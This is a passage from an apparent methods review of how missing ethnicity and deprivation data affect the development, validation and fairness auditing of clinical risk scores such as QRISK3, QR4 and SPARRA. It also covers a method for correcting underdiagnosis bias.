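Complete-case analysis and submodels succeed in the same rows of the development column because a patient with complete data gets the submodel fitted to complete records, which is the complete-case model. Multiple imputation that includes the outcome is the best general choice for such a score, and Tsvetanova and colleagues recommend it for both development and validation. The third and fifth rows are the worrying ones for ethnicity, because whether it is recorded may well depend on ethnicity itself. In those situations, a developer can sometimes fit a sound model but cannot reliably estimate its accuracy from incomplete validation data.

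If a score accepts missing values, however, the only dependable approach was to handle them the same way in development, validation and the clinic. For example, if doctors were going to replace missing values with averages, using any other method in development made calibration worse, regardless of why the values were missing.

In some of the simulation's scenarios, both predictors raise the log-odds by 0.5 per standard deviation and have a correlation of 0.75. If a patient is two standard deviations above average on the known predictor, the best guess for the missing one is 1.5 standard deviations above average, so the patient's log-odds should be about 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 above the baseline. Filling in the average instead gives 0.5 × 2 + 0 = 1.0, which makes the predicted odds less than half what they should be. If the developer had also filled in averages when fitting the model,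 the known predictor's weight would have been larger, which would have made up part of the shortfall.

This mismatch also affects validation. Researchers often validate a score using multiple imputation when clinics replace missing values with averages, so the published accuracy is wrong for the score as doctors use it. The size of this error depended mainly on the method used in validation and hardly at all on how the developer built the model. Anyone validating an existing score should therefore fill in missing values the way the clinic will, even if the developer used a different method.

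Tsvetanova and colleagues recommend single regression imputation or submodels for scores that accept missing values, because a developer can publish the equations and any clinic can apply them. Multiple imputation without the outcome would also have to be used at every stage, and few clinics could run it.

The case for matching is stronger for development than for validation. The researchers defined the correct accuracy as the figure obtained with the clinic's own method, so a matching validation had zero error by definition. Samples of 100,000 also make it hard to see the main weakness of submodels, which is that some patterns of missing data have few patients. A matched method can also be a poor one. If a score assumed at all three stages that everyone with missing ethnicity was White, its reported overall accuracy would be correct, but it would still underestimate the Pakistani man's risk.

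### The lung surgery data

Tsvetanova and colleagues repeated the comparison on real data from 6,600 patients who had part of a lung removed in Manchester or Liverpool between 2012 and 2018. The models estimated the risk of dying within 90 days from twelve predictors, which did not include ethnicity. In that time, 204 patients (3.1%) died. A lung function measurement was missing for 18.3% of patients, creatinine (a blood test of kidney function) for 9.2% and body mass index for 8.6%. The researchers developed models on 100 random samples of the patients and tested each model on all 6,600.

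Single regression imputation and multiple imputation were nearly interchangeable here, so validating a score with one gave a nearly correct estimate of its accuracy in a clinic using the other. Filling in average values, complete-case analysis and submodels gave clearly different estimates, and a score that used submodels had to be validated with submodels. The milder results may partly reflect the data, since the registry had removed every variable that was missing for more than 20% of patients. No one could check the advice for scores that require complete data, because the true values of the missing measurements were unknown.

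### QRISK3 in development and in use

QRISK3 treats its missing values in three ways, depending on the predictor.

QRISK3's developers used the outcome to help impute missing clinical measurements and smoking status, but the outcome isn't yet known when the score is used on a patient. QRISK's demonstration calculator lets users leave cholesterol, blood pressure and body mass index blank, and Hong and colleagues report that QRISK3 then substitutes an average for the patient's age and sex. Tsvetanova and colleagues warn about such mismatches between how missing data are handled in development and in use. They use QRISK as their example and argue that it would ideally have two models, one for patients with complete data and one for the rest.

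Nearly three quarters of the patients in the validation data also lacked at least one of these values, and the developers again filled the gaps by multiple imputation. The published accuracy figures therefore describe a score based on more information than the one a doctor gets after leaving fields blank.

QRISK3 handles missing ethnicity the same way at the point of care as in development. The developers counted patients with no recorded ethnicity as White, and the score has no separate setting for them. The openEHR Foundation (2021), which publishes standards for health records, uses the label "white or not stated" in its version of QRISK3. A doctor who leaves ethnicity unstated therefore gets the prediction for a White patient.

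This consistency has a drawback for White patients as well as for minorities. Ethnicity was recorded for 64.9% of the women and 59.7% of the men in the development data, so patients with no recorded ethnicity made up about 40% of the women and 45% of the men in the "White" category. If the patients with no recorded ethnicity were healthier than their other predictors suggested, the score is a little too low for White patients.

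The handling of missing deprivation data is the least satisfactory of the three. The developers excluded patients without a Townsend score because they thought the scores were unlikely to be missing at random and that imputing them would be inappropriate. But the calculator accepts a blank postcode, and it cannot calculate a risk without some value for deprivation. If it substitutes an average, as it does for the clinical measurements, a homeless patient gets the Townsend score of someone in an average neighbourhood.

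### QR4, the proposed successor

Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues changed how they handled missing ethnicity in QR4, which they describe in *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*. They used the records of 9.98 million adults in England, 62.0% of whom had a recorded ethnicity. They filled in missing ethnicity and clinical measurements by multiple imputation, with the outcome in the imputation model, so patients with missing ethnicity are no longer all counted as White. They still excluded patients without a Townsend score, reasoning that these patients are often temporary or incompletely registered and lack a lot of other data too.

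Hippisley-Cox and colleagues expect doctors to collect any missing information during the consultation. If doctors do, their approach of multiple imputation with the outcome included, in both development and validation, is the one Tsvetanova and colleagues recommend for a score that needs complete data. The assumption is reasonable for ethnicity, smoking and blood pressure, but weaker for cholesterol, which needs a blood test, and for a patient with no address.

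The validation did use simple substitution for the 3.5 million patients from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, who had no Townsend scores. The researchers gave all of them a score of zero, close to the English average of 0.7. Only 35.5% had a recorded ethnicity. Among women, QR4 had a C-statistic of 0.835 and a calibration slope of 1.21 in these three nations, compared with 0.864 and 0.87 in England. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues attribute the poorer calibration to the lack of linked hospital and death records, which left some heart attacks and strokes uncounted. That is probably the main cause, but giving everyone the same deprivation score would also spread predictions too narrowly, which raises the slope.

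### Do simple substitutes do well enough?

Some evidence suggests that the choice of method matters little in practice. In *Population median imputation was noninferior to complex approaches for imputing missing values*, Berkelmans, Read and colleagues (2022) compared five ways of scoring individual patients with missing data, using cardiovascular risk models for people with diabetes. They developed the models on 419,533 patients in a Swedish registry and tested them on 226,953 in a Scottish one. Two methods used submodels, one predicted the missing value from the patient's other data, and one filled in the population median. The fifth, which they called "naïve", built a model from published hazard ratios and population statistics, and is not a form of complete-case analysis.

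Every method gave a C-statistic of about 0.82 in Sweden and 0.74 in Scotland. The results differed only when the researchers deleted patients' ages, the most important predictor. Berkelmans and colleagues conclude that using the median is good enough as long as the strongest predictors are known.

This conclusion does not carry over easily to ethnicity. A cardiovascular score has many predictors, and age dominates the ranking, so a wrong value for a weaker predictor barely changes the C-statistic. Tsvetanova and colleagues simulated models with only two predictors, so each one mattered more. Ethnicity is a weak predictor across the whole population but a strong one for a few groups. Scoring the Pakistani man as White cuts his predicted risk by more than a third, but a C-statistic or calibration plot for all 226,953 people would probably not show this.

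A patient's older record may be the most useful substitute for a missing value. In *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues tested methods that could run in real time, using data from 886 children on ventilators in a San Francisco intensive care unit. They filled the original gaps to make a complete dataset, deleted clinical measurements from it in 300 different ways, and imputed them without using the outcome. Carrying forward the child's last recorded value gave the smallest errors, ahead of a much more complex random forest, and generally the best predictions.

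This method should work better for ethnicity than for blood pressure, because ethnicity seldom changes. It involves searching the patient's previous GP and hospital records before using an average. The recorded ethnicity is least reliable for patients coded as Mixed, about a third of whom had a conflicting entry in Andrews and colleagues' data. Using an old postcode is riskier, since people often lose their home or move because their circumstances have changed.

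Digitale and colleagues also tested gradient-boosted trees, a type of machine-learning model that accepts missing values without imputation. At each split, the software sends patients with a missing value down whichever branch fits the development data better. This worked reasonably well, but the model in effect learns an "unknown" category, so a change in how data are recorded can distort its predictions in the same way.

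### A separate model for each ethnic group

*Mitigating health inequities with machine learning* (2026) uses submodels differently, dividing patients by ethnicity. The study used linked NHS records of 2.42 million people in England who had had COVID-19 to predict who would have a cardiovascular event within a year. It compared one model for everyone with separate models for Asian, Black, White, Mixed, Other and Unknown ethnicity, and for 19 more detailed groups. With four ways of choosing predictors from 51 candidates, it built 104 ethnicity-specific models in all.

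A model for people of unknown ethnicity is a pattern submodel. It lets the hospital or GP score these patients without guessing their ethnicity, and it can capture how people with missing data differ from others. But it depends on how the NHS recorded ethnicity during the pandemic, and would need refitting as the records became more complete.

The separate models mostly performed about as well as the single model in ranking patients and in net benefit, with some improvement in calibration. The clearest gains in AUROC were 2.0% for African patients and 5.9% for Arab patients, although the interquartile range for Arab patients was wide (2.0% to 10.1%). Choosing predictors by machine learning instead of using QRISK3's raised the AUROC by 3.0% on average, more than most groups gained from a separate model. Separate models did worse than a shared one in the much smaller colorectal cancer study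 by Khor and colleagues. Separate models seem to need national-scale samples, and even then most groups gain little.

### Neural networks that skip imputation

Submodels waste data because each is fitted only to patients with the same pattern of missing values, and they fail when a new patient has a pattern that never occurred in development. Hong and colleagues designed a neural network to avoid both problems. One part of the network compresses the pattern of missing values into a short list of numbers, so that similar patterns get similar numbers. A second part does the same for the recorded values, given the pattern. A survival model then uses both lists to predict risk over time, and all the parts are trained together. The model never fills in missing values, so it works the same way in development, validation and the clinic.

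The researchers first tested it on simulated data for 50,000 patients with 20 predictors, 15 of which could be missing. A patient's underlying health affected both the outcome and which values were missing. The table shows the average squared gap between the predicted and true risk curves, so lower is better. In the second column, the test patients had patterns of missing values that did not occur in the development data. In the third, the reasons for missing values differed between development and testing.

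| Method | Same gaps | New patterns | Changed reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | 0.176 | 0.254 | 0.176 |
| Single regression imputation | 0.167 | 0.231 | 0.166 |
| Multiple imputation with the outcome | 0.182 | 0.222 | 0.178 |
| Multiple imputation without the outcome | 0.206 | 0.256 | 0.202 |
| Missing indicators | 0.158 | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| Neural network without imputation | 0.158 | 0.196 | 0.163 |

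The network had its clearest advantage with new patterns of missing data, where its error was 12% lower than that of the next best method. Missing indicators did equally well when the missingness stayed the same, but their error rose by 8% when the reasons for it changed, as expected if the meaning of "unknown" had shifted. Single regression imputation was almost unaffected by the change and performed nearly as well as the network. All six methods had C-statistics within 0.01 of each other in the first and third columns.

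The gains on real GP records were smaller. Hong and colleagues predicted chronic kidney disease in 77,175 Londoners, cardiovascular disease in 36,457 with type 2 diabetes, and death in 64,586. The network's C-statistic for kidney disease was 0.78, the same as with missing indicators or single regression, but the network fit the data better on a measure that also reflects the accuracy of the predicted risks. For cardiovascular disease, every method scored between 0.55 and 0.58 because the available predictors carried little information. When models for death were trained in London and tested in North East England, the network scored 0.70, slightly below the 0.705 for plain averages.

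Only laboratory results were missing in these three datasets, and ethnicity and deprivation were complete. The kidney data had 28 laboratory tests and 9,505 different combinations of missing results, enough to justify a neural network. If a score can be missing only ethnicity and deprivation, there are four combinations, and the developer can publish an equation for each.

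## How can fairness be checked when group membership is unknown?

An audit of how well a score works in each ethnic group needs ethnicity data, even if the score itself does not use ethnicity. Most auditors exclude patients with no recorded ethnicity, so their results describe only the remaining patients. In English GP records, patients with recorded ethnicity are older and sicker than those without.

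### How selective recording distorts an audit

In this invented example, a score gives everyone a risk of 10%. This is correct for the majority, who all have a recorded ethnicity. The minority has 1,000 patients, some without a recorded ethnicity. The table shows two ways the audit could go wrong.

| Minority patients | Gap hidden | Gap created |
|---|---|---|
| Events among all 1,000 | 150 | 100 |
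| Predicted events among all 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| True O:E ratio | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Patients with recorded ethnicity | 900 | 600 |
| Events among them | 90 | 90 |
| Predicted events among them | 90 | 60 |
| O:E ratio in the audit | 1.0 | 1.5 |

In the first column, staff recorded ethnicity for 60% of the patients who had the event and 95% of those who did not, as could happen if many patients died before anyone asked them. The audit finds nothing wrong, although the score predicts only two thirds of the minority's events. In the second column, the rates are 90% and 57%, perhaps because hospital staff asked patients about their ethnicity after the event. The score is correct, but the audit finds serious underprediction.

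Both distortions follow from one identity:

O:E in the audit = true O:E × (share of events with recorded ethnicity) / (share of predicted events with recorded ethnicity)

In the first column, this gives 1.5 × 0.6 / 0.9 = 1.0. If the two shares are equal within a group, the audit gives the right ratio for that group, however many patients it leaves out.

An auditor can do a partial check by calculating the O:E ratio for all patients whose ethnicity is missing. In the first column, these patients had 60 events when the score predicted 10, a ratio of 6. In the second, they had 10 events when the score predicted 40, a ratio of 0.25. Either result should make the auditor distrust the main comparison. A ratio near 1 is only mildly reassuring, because errors in different ethnic groups can cancel out.

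### Two Scottish audits

The SPARRA score estimates the chance of an emergency hospital admission within a year for about 80% of people in Scotland. GPs use it to decide who might benefit from preventive care. It uses age, sex, deprivation, hospital records and prescriptions, but not ethnicity. Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, compared the scores of 4.29 million people in May 2016 with their admissions and deaths over the following year. Public Health Scotland supplied ethnicity from several other datasets, including COVID-19 vaccination records.

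Ethnicity was still missing for 11.5% of the cohort. These people had a mean age of 61.8, compared with 41.4 for White people and 39.3 for non-White people, but they were no more likely than others to live in the most deprived areas. Thoma and colleagues suggest that differences in vaccine uptake could explain the age gap. Death is another likely reason, because vaccination began more than four years after the date of the scores and nobody who died in between could have their ethnicity recorded that way. The audit counted deaths as events, so missing ethnicity among people who died would remove events from every ethnic group, as in the "gap hidden" column.

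The AUROC was lower among both White and non-White people than in the whole cohort, probably because the whole cohort also included people with no recorded ethnicity. Their ages varied more than those of either group, and a wider age range raises the AUROC.

SPARRA was well calibrated by age, sex, deprivation and type of area. The researchers say the pattern of missing data makes calibration by ethnicity hard to interpret. The ethnicity labels also look doubtful. The published table classes 21.8% of the cohort as non-White, but well under a tenth of Scotland's population is non-White. This contradicts the researchers' statement that White people are over-represented in the cohort.

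A second Scottish team could not audit its model by ethnicity at all. *Supporting long-term condition management* (Burns, Cushing and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts death within 12 months for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Of the roughly 57,500 patients in the team's Glasgow data, 82.3% were White and 16.3% (about 9,400) had no recorded ethnicity. All other groups combined made up the remaining 1.4%, or about 800 people.

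Even with complete records for those 800 patients, the test set would have included far too few deaths among them to measure calibration. The team held back 15% of patients for testing, or about 120 of the 800. At the cohort's death rate of 8.3% a year, about ten of those 120 would die in the year after a prediction.

The same team had nearly complete deprivation data, and auditing the model by deprivation changed how it was used. The model flagged a larger share of patients in affluent areas, so it caught more of the deaths there but also raised more false alarms. The difference was small at low thresholds and grew at higher ones. Burns and colleagues tried a training method that balances performance between groups, but it made the model worse overall. They chose a threshold of 25% instead, partly because the difference between areas was small there. They had no way to check for a similar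 fault by ethnicity.

### Broad categories

A recorded ethnicity can be too broad for a fairness audit. American hospitals usually code both Indian and Chinese patients as "Asian". Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) used data from 418,000 emergency department visits to test five risk scores in 26 finer groups (*Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*). Across three outcomes and four measures of performance, the scores worked significantly better for some groups than others within the same broad category. These differences were often larger than the differences between broad categories.

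The finer groups differed in how often they had the outcome, their typical predictor values and how strongly the predictors were related to the outcome. Suppose a score predicts 100 events among Indian patients and 100 among Chinese patients, but 140 occur in the first group and 60 in the second. The observed-to-expected (O:E) ratios are 1.4 and 0.6, but the ratio for the combined "Asian" group is 1. SPARRA's comparison uses even broader groups, White and non-White.

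Finer categories leave fewer events in each group. The 95% margin of error for an O:E ratio is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of events, so it is about 10% with 400 events, 20% with 100 and 39% with 25. With 25 events, an auditor could easily miss that a score underpredicts risk by a quarter.

*KAISEN* (2026), which tests audit methods for clinical risk models, points out that an audit may find no disparity because there is none, because it examined the wrong features, or because the group was too small, and that the output looks the same in each case. An audit can examine the wrong features by checking only one attribute at a time. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that a model can look acceptable by race and by sex while harming a group defined by both, such as Black women.

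### Errors in proxies

When ethnicity is missing, auditors can use the same proxies as developers, with the same risk of putting patients in the wrong group.

In a hypothetical cohort of 8,000 majority and 2,000 minority patients, a score gives everyone a risk of 8%. This is correct for the majority, who have 640 events, but the minority has 240 events rather than the predicted 160. A proxy for group membership correctly labels 90% of the majority and 80% of the minority, or 88% of patients overall.

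| How the auditor groups patients | O:E ratio, minority | O:E ratio, majority |
|---|---|---|
| True ethnicity | 240 / 160 = 1.50 | 640 / 640 = 1.00 |
| Proxy, errors unrelated to risk | 256 / 192 = 1.33 | 624 / 608 = 1.03 |
| Proxy, errors related to risk | 320 / 192 = 1.67 | 560 / 608 = 0.92 |

In the second row, 800 of the 2,400 patients the proxy labels "minority" belong to the majority group, which dilutes the excess events in the labelled group. The gap shrinks by about two fifths.

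In the third row, the proxy makes the same number of mistakes, but it relies on neighbourhood, and people in minority neighbourhoods have a higher risk whatever their ethnicity. The minority patients it correctly identifies have a risk of 13.5%, while those it misses have a risk of 6%. The majority patients it mislabels have a risk of 13%. The measured gap is now 50% larger than the real one. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in their survey of this research, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, that a weak proxy can make bias look smaller or larger than it is. An auditor cannot tell which will happen from the proxy's accuracy alone.

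### What a proxy audit can guarantee

In *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025) try to limit how large the true error could be under two standards of fairness. A model is multiaccurate if its predictions are right on average in every group, including overlapping ones such as women and Black women. It is multicalibrated if its predictions are also right on average at each level of predicted risk within every group. Unlike equal error rates, these standards do not require the model to treat groups with different risks alike.

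They measure a group's error as its share of the population multiplied by the average error in its predicted risk. They prove that

true group's error ≤ proxy group's error + the smaller of e and √(B × e)

where e is the share of people whom the proxy puts on the wrong side of the group's boundary and B is the model's Brier score. An auditor can calculate everything on the right without linking anyone's ethnicity to their outcome. The proof makes no assumption about why the proxy goes wrong, so the limit holds for both kinds of proxy error in the table.

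Because this limit is so general, it is very loose when the outcome is uncommon. In the second row of the table, the proxy group's error is 0.0064, e is 0.12 and B is 0.080, so the limit is 0.0064 + 0.098, or about 0.104. The minority is a fifth of the population, so its average predicted risk could be wrong by up to 52 percentage points, although the actual error is 4 points. Even if the model had no error in the proxy groups, the proxy would have to be wrong for no more than 0.4% of patients to guarantee an error of at most 2 points.

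Bharti and colleagues also show how to lower the limit. Their software repeatedly finds the proxy group and risk level with the largest error and corrects the predictions there. They tested this on 127,118 chest X-rays, with three models for detecting fluid around the lungs and with proxies that estimated race and sex from the image. For the weakest model, the limit on the multicalibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.13. The limits for the other two started at 0.11 and 0.12, and the correction hardly lowered them.

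Predictions for a small group can still be poor under a limit of 0.13, because the error measure includes the group's share of the population. If a group makes up 5% of patients, its error cannot exceed 0.05, even if every prediction for it is wrong. The guarantee also depends on knowing e, which researchers usually estimate, like the accuracy of imputation, from people whose ethnicity is recorded.

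### Confidence intervals around the wrong value

An ordinary confidence interval allows for the limited number of patients but not for errors in the proxy. In the second row of the table, the minority's O:E ratio of 1.33 has a 95% interval of about 1.17 to 1.50, which barely reaches the true value. With ten times as many patients, the interval would narrow to 1.28 to 1.38 and exclude the true value.

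In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) used a model to fill in missing sensitive attributes in data on American incomes, re-arrests and photographs of celebrities. When the model was less than 90% accurate, their intervals for fairness often missed the values calculated from the true attributes. At about 90% accuracy, the intervals were mostly sound.

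Their remedy combines a large sample without the attribute and a small one with it:

1. Measure the gap between proxy groups in the large sample, with its confidence interval.
2. In the small sample, measure the gap twice, once with the true groups and once with the proxy groups, and calculate an interval for the difference.
3. Add the two intervals together.

The corrected interval is wider but allows for the proxy's mistakes. In the experiments, 50 people with a known attribute were enough to correct intervals based on 2,000 to 2,500 people without it. None of the data were clinical, and the gaps measured were in yes-or-no decisions. A rare outcome would need a larger sample, since 50 patients with a 10% risk have only about five events.

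The small sample must also resemble the large one. Patients with a recorded ethnicity may not resemble the large sample, because ethnicity is recorded selectively. It would be safer to pick patients at random from those with missing ethnicity and ask them their ethnicity, although some would not reply.

### Ethnicity that arrives late

An audit done soon after a score comes into use will also lack ethnicity for some patients, because it reaches the database only later. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, studied 5.3 million American adults whose race or ethnicity eventually appeared in a national database of primary care records. It arrived late for 73% of them, and at least 60 days late for more than half. Part of the delay came from practices sending data late rather than staff being slow to ask.

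The late group was slightly older and more often White, made more visits and had more illness. In the English data, by contrast, people with missing ethnicity were healthier. The two findings are compatible because Gosciak and colleagues excluded about 900,000 patients who had no usable race or ethnicity recorded at any date. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that complicated cases may create more paperwork, which delays the recording of demographic details.

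To measure the effect, they calculated how common six diagnoses, tests and procedures were in each group among 1.78 million patients from the first quarter of 2018. They did this first with the race data available at the end of the quarter, when 59% of patients had a recorded race, and again when the race data were complete, so only the group labels differed between the two calculations.

The early figures were too low by about 2 percentage points on average. They were too low for nearly every group, so the differences between groups had smaller errors, of 0.6 to 2.1 points depending on the outcome. Errors were larger in smaller areas. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data showed a gap of more than 5 points. In individual practices, 13% of the early figures were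 wrong by more than 10 points.

Estimating race from names and addresses brought the figures for each group closer to the final ones for all six outcomes, but it significantly improved estimates of the differences between groups for only three. It also often overestimated how common illness was in minority groups.

The study measured how common the outcomes were and did not test a risk score. But calibration depends on the same counts of events, so an early audit of a score would face the same problem. The practical answer is to repeat the audit as race is recorded for more patients. In these data, 99.85% of patients had a recorded race after three years. Gosciak and colleagues also warn that a health provider could get a more favourable audit because of the delay, whether or not it intended to.

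### Net benefit in each group

Even with complete data, an auditor has to decide what to compare. Many fairness audits require equal error rates across groups, but a model may predict every patient's risk correctly and still have unequal error rates. Suppose that group X has 900 patients with a risk of 5% and 100 with a risk of 20%, that group Y has 500 of each, and that the model predicts all these risks correctly. If doctors treat patients whose risk is above 10%, they miss 45 of the 65 expected events in group X (69%) and 25 of the 125 in group Y (20%). They could equalise these rates only by treating low-risk people in group X or by refusing treatment to high-risk people in group Y.

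Thoma and colleagues argue for these reasons against adjusting SPARRA to equalise its error rates. The adjustment would make the score predict admissions less accurately, without obviously improving anyone's health.

Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, propose comparing how much good the score does in each group. Ordinary net benefit does not work for this, because it is zero in every group when doctors treat no one, although that policy does more harm where the disease is common. Their version adds the group's starting position:

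subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit

Here π is the share of the group who would have the outcome without treatment, and λ is the proportion of those cases that treatment prevents. A value of 1 means that the outcome places no burden on the group.

The measure was tested on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, using a model that predicted type 2 diabetes within five years. Anyone with a predicted risk of at least 15% would be offered a diet and exercise programme that prevents 58% of cases. The figures are per 10,000 people.

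| Ethnic group | No one gets the programme | Model with ethnicity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |

Every group gained, and the gap between Asian and White people narrowed from 421 to 373 units. A model without ethnicity underpredicted risk for Asian people, who received 32 fewer units than under the model that included it. Offering the programme to a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25 units, but did so by making both groups worse off.

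For lung cancer screening, a model with the Townsend deprivation score did no better in any deprivation fifth than one without it. In a hypothetical scenario where only 3% of people could have a scan, using a lower threshold in the most deprived fifth of areas could raise that group's benefit by up to 4.2 units per 10,000 people, while reducing the whole population's benefit by at most 0.8. The measure shows the size of this trade-off, but whether it is worthwhile is a question of values.

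The measure still requires each patient's group, and selective recording of group can distort the result badly. In the "gap hidden" column of the first table, the audit would show an event rate of 10% in the minority when the true rate was 15%. The group would look better off by 500 units per 10,000, nine times the gain of Asian people in the diabetes example. This was not a concern in UK Biobank, where only 0.3% of people had no recorded ethnicity.

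### Guidelines, practice and law

Published studies have rarely included this kind of audit. Rountree and Lin's *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reviewed 45 prominent articles on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19 and found that none reported a fairness metric. The review looked for measures such as equalised odds, which requires equal error rates across groups, so it does not show how many articles reported calibration by ethnic group.

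The search for articles took place in November 2023, before the publication of TRIPOD+AI, the current guideline on reporting clinical prediction models. According to Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, 11 of its 27 items call for developers to consider underserved groups. They also cite it to support focusing on groups with known health inequalities, because no dataset is large enough to test every combination of attributes.

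The law can also limit what an auditor knows about group membership. Wang, Yin and colleagues note that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the collection of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin. The problem is harder for American lenders, because regulators expect them to treat applicants of every race fairly without collecting or using information about race.

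## What if diagnoses are missed more often in some groups?

Complete ethnicity data cannot correct a risk score if doctors miss the disease itself more often in one group. Developers fit models to recorded diagnoses, so a patient with an undiagnosed disease counts as healthy. Let Y = 1 if the patient has the disease and D = 1 if the record contains a diagnosis. If doctors never diagnose a disease that isn't there, the model estimates

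P(D = 1 | X, A) = P(Y = 1 | X, A) × P(D = 1 | Y = 1, X, A)

The last term is the share of cases that doctors diagnose. If this share is lower in one group, the model underestimates that group's risk, and adding ethnicity as a predictor does not help. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues make the same point about diabetes scores.

About 30% of people in England with type 2 diabetes or high blood pressure are undiagnosed, according to Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*. Unequal testing is one cause of unequal diagnosis. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, call unequal testing "disparate censorship" when untested patients are counted as disease-free. A group that is tested less does not always have more missed cases, because its untested patients may be healthy.

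### When leaving out ethnicity helps

In this invented example, the minority makes up 20% of patients and has a true risk of 12%, compared with 10% for the majority. Doctors diagnose 80% of the majority's cases. The two columns differ only in the share of the minority's cases that doctors diagnose.

| | 50% of minority cases diagnosed | 80% of minority cases diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded risk, majority and minority | 8.0% and 6.0% | 8.0% and 9.6% |
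| Attribute-blind prediction | 7.6% | 8.3% |
| Minority's true O:E ratio, model with ethnicity | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Minority's true O:E ratio, attribute-blind model | 1.58 | 1.44 |

Leaving out ethnicity helps minority patients in the first column, because a model that includes ethnicity predicts a lower risk for them based on their having fewer diagnoses. It harms them in the second column, because their higher recorded risk is real.

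Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, give a general rule. Developers should leave out a predictor if, with the other predictors held fixed, it is correlated with the recorded outcome in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. The first column meets this condition. But to apply the rule, a developer has to know which group truly has the higher risk, and cannot work this out from the diagnoses alone.

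An audit against recorded diagnoses would make the wrong model look better. In the first column, the model with ethnicity would have an O:E ratio of 1.0 in both groups. The attribute-blind model would have a ratio of 0.79 in the minority group, so it would seem to overpredict their risk when it actually underpredicts that risk by more than a third.

### Filling in missed diagnoses

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues developed a way to correct for unequal diagnosis and compared three models, which they call naive, blind and imputed. These words have different meanings here from those in the rest of the comparison:

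- The **naive** model uses all the predictors, including the sensitive attributes, to predict recorded diagnoses. It is not a complete-case model.
- The **blind** model also predicts recorded diagnoses, but without the sensitive attributes.
- The **imputed** model uses all the predictors, but the researchers first fill in some of the missed diagnoses. What they impute is the outcome, not the attribute.

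They estimate the missed diagnoses with a hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence of unseen states from the traces they leave in the data. It works as follows:

1. In each period, a patient has no disease, early disease or late disease. Patients can get worse but not better, and only a test reveals their stage.
2. The chance of a test depends on the patient's stage and group. In late disease it is the same for everyone, on the assumption that symptoms will prompt a test.
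3. The software finds the rates of disease, progression and testing that best explain the records. Each period's record shows a negative test, an early diagnosis, a late diagnosis or nothing.
4. For each undiagnosed patient in the less-tested group, the software estimates the chance that they would have had a diagnosis at the reference group's testing rate. It then draws a new outcome at random using that chance, scaled so that the group's total comes out right. Existing diagnoses stay as they are.
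5. The developer fits an ordinary risk model to the new outcomes.

The stage at diagnosis is an important clue to missed diagnoses, because doctors tend to find the disease later in groups they test less. Suppose 10% of patients with early disease progress to late disease in each period. If doctors test 10% of early cases per period, they catch about 53% of them before they progress. If they test 5%, they catch about 34%.

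The method estimates who would have a diagnosis if doctors tested everyone as often as they test the reference group. Because doctors still miss some cases in that group, this is not the same as estimating who has the disease.

### Results in simulated patients

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues simulated 50,000 patients over ten periods and repeated this 200 times. A fifth of the patients belonged to an underdiagnosed group, whose early cases were tested half as often as those in the reference group. The researchers then checked the models on new patients whose testing did not depend on their group. The table gives the O:E ratio in the underdiagnosed group.

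| Scenario | Naive | Blind | Imputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the method's assumptions hold | 1.34 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Tests miss 10% of early and 5% of late cases | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Disease progresses faster in the underdiagnosed group | 1.28 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Some patients already have undiagnosed disease at the start | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.01 |

When the assumptions held, filling in the missed diagnoses removed almost all of the error. Leaving out the attribute made little difference, probably because the group's higher rate of disease and lower rate of testing nearly cancelled out in the records. The AUROC in this group was 0.70 for all three models.

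Imperfect tests were the biggest problem. The method assumes that patients who test negative are healthy, so if a later test finds late disease, it estimates that the disease developed very quickly. It estimated that 65% of early cases progressed in each period, when the true figure was 10%. The imputed model was still better calibrated than the other two, but it corrected less than half of the error.

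Faster disease progression in one group is hard to distinguish from less testing, since both lead to later diagnoses. When one group's disease progressed faster, the method filled in too many cases and the imputed model overpredicted risk.

### Chronic kidney disease in UK Biobank

The researchers then applied the method to 123,460 UK Biobank participants with linked GP records and no diagnosis of chronic kidney disease. Over the next five years, 3,524 (2.9%) were diagnosed with it. The models predicted diagnosis from age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation, body mass index, smoking, diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease, except that the blind model left out sex, ethnicity and deprivation. The researchers filled in missing predictor values once, before fitting the models, so the comparison does not test ways of handling missing ethnicity.

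The overall AUROC was 0.732 for the naive model, 0.731 for the blind model and 0.732 for the imputed model. The O:E ratios differed much more:

| Group | Naive | Blind | Imputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.01 |
| White | 1.53 | 1.51 | 1.01 |
| Non-White | 1.30 | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Most deprived fifth | 1.45 | 1.66 | 1.00 |
| Other four fifths | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.01 |
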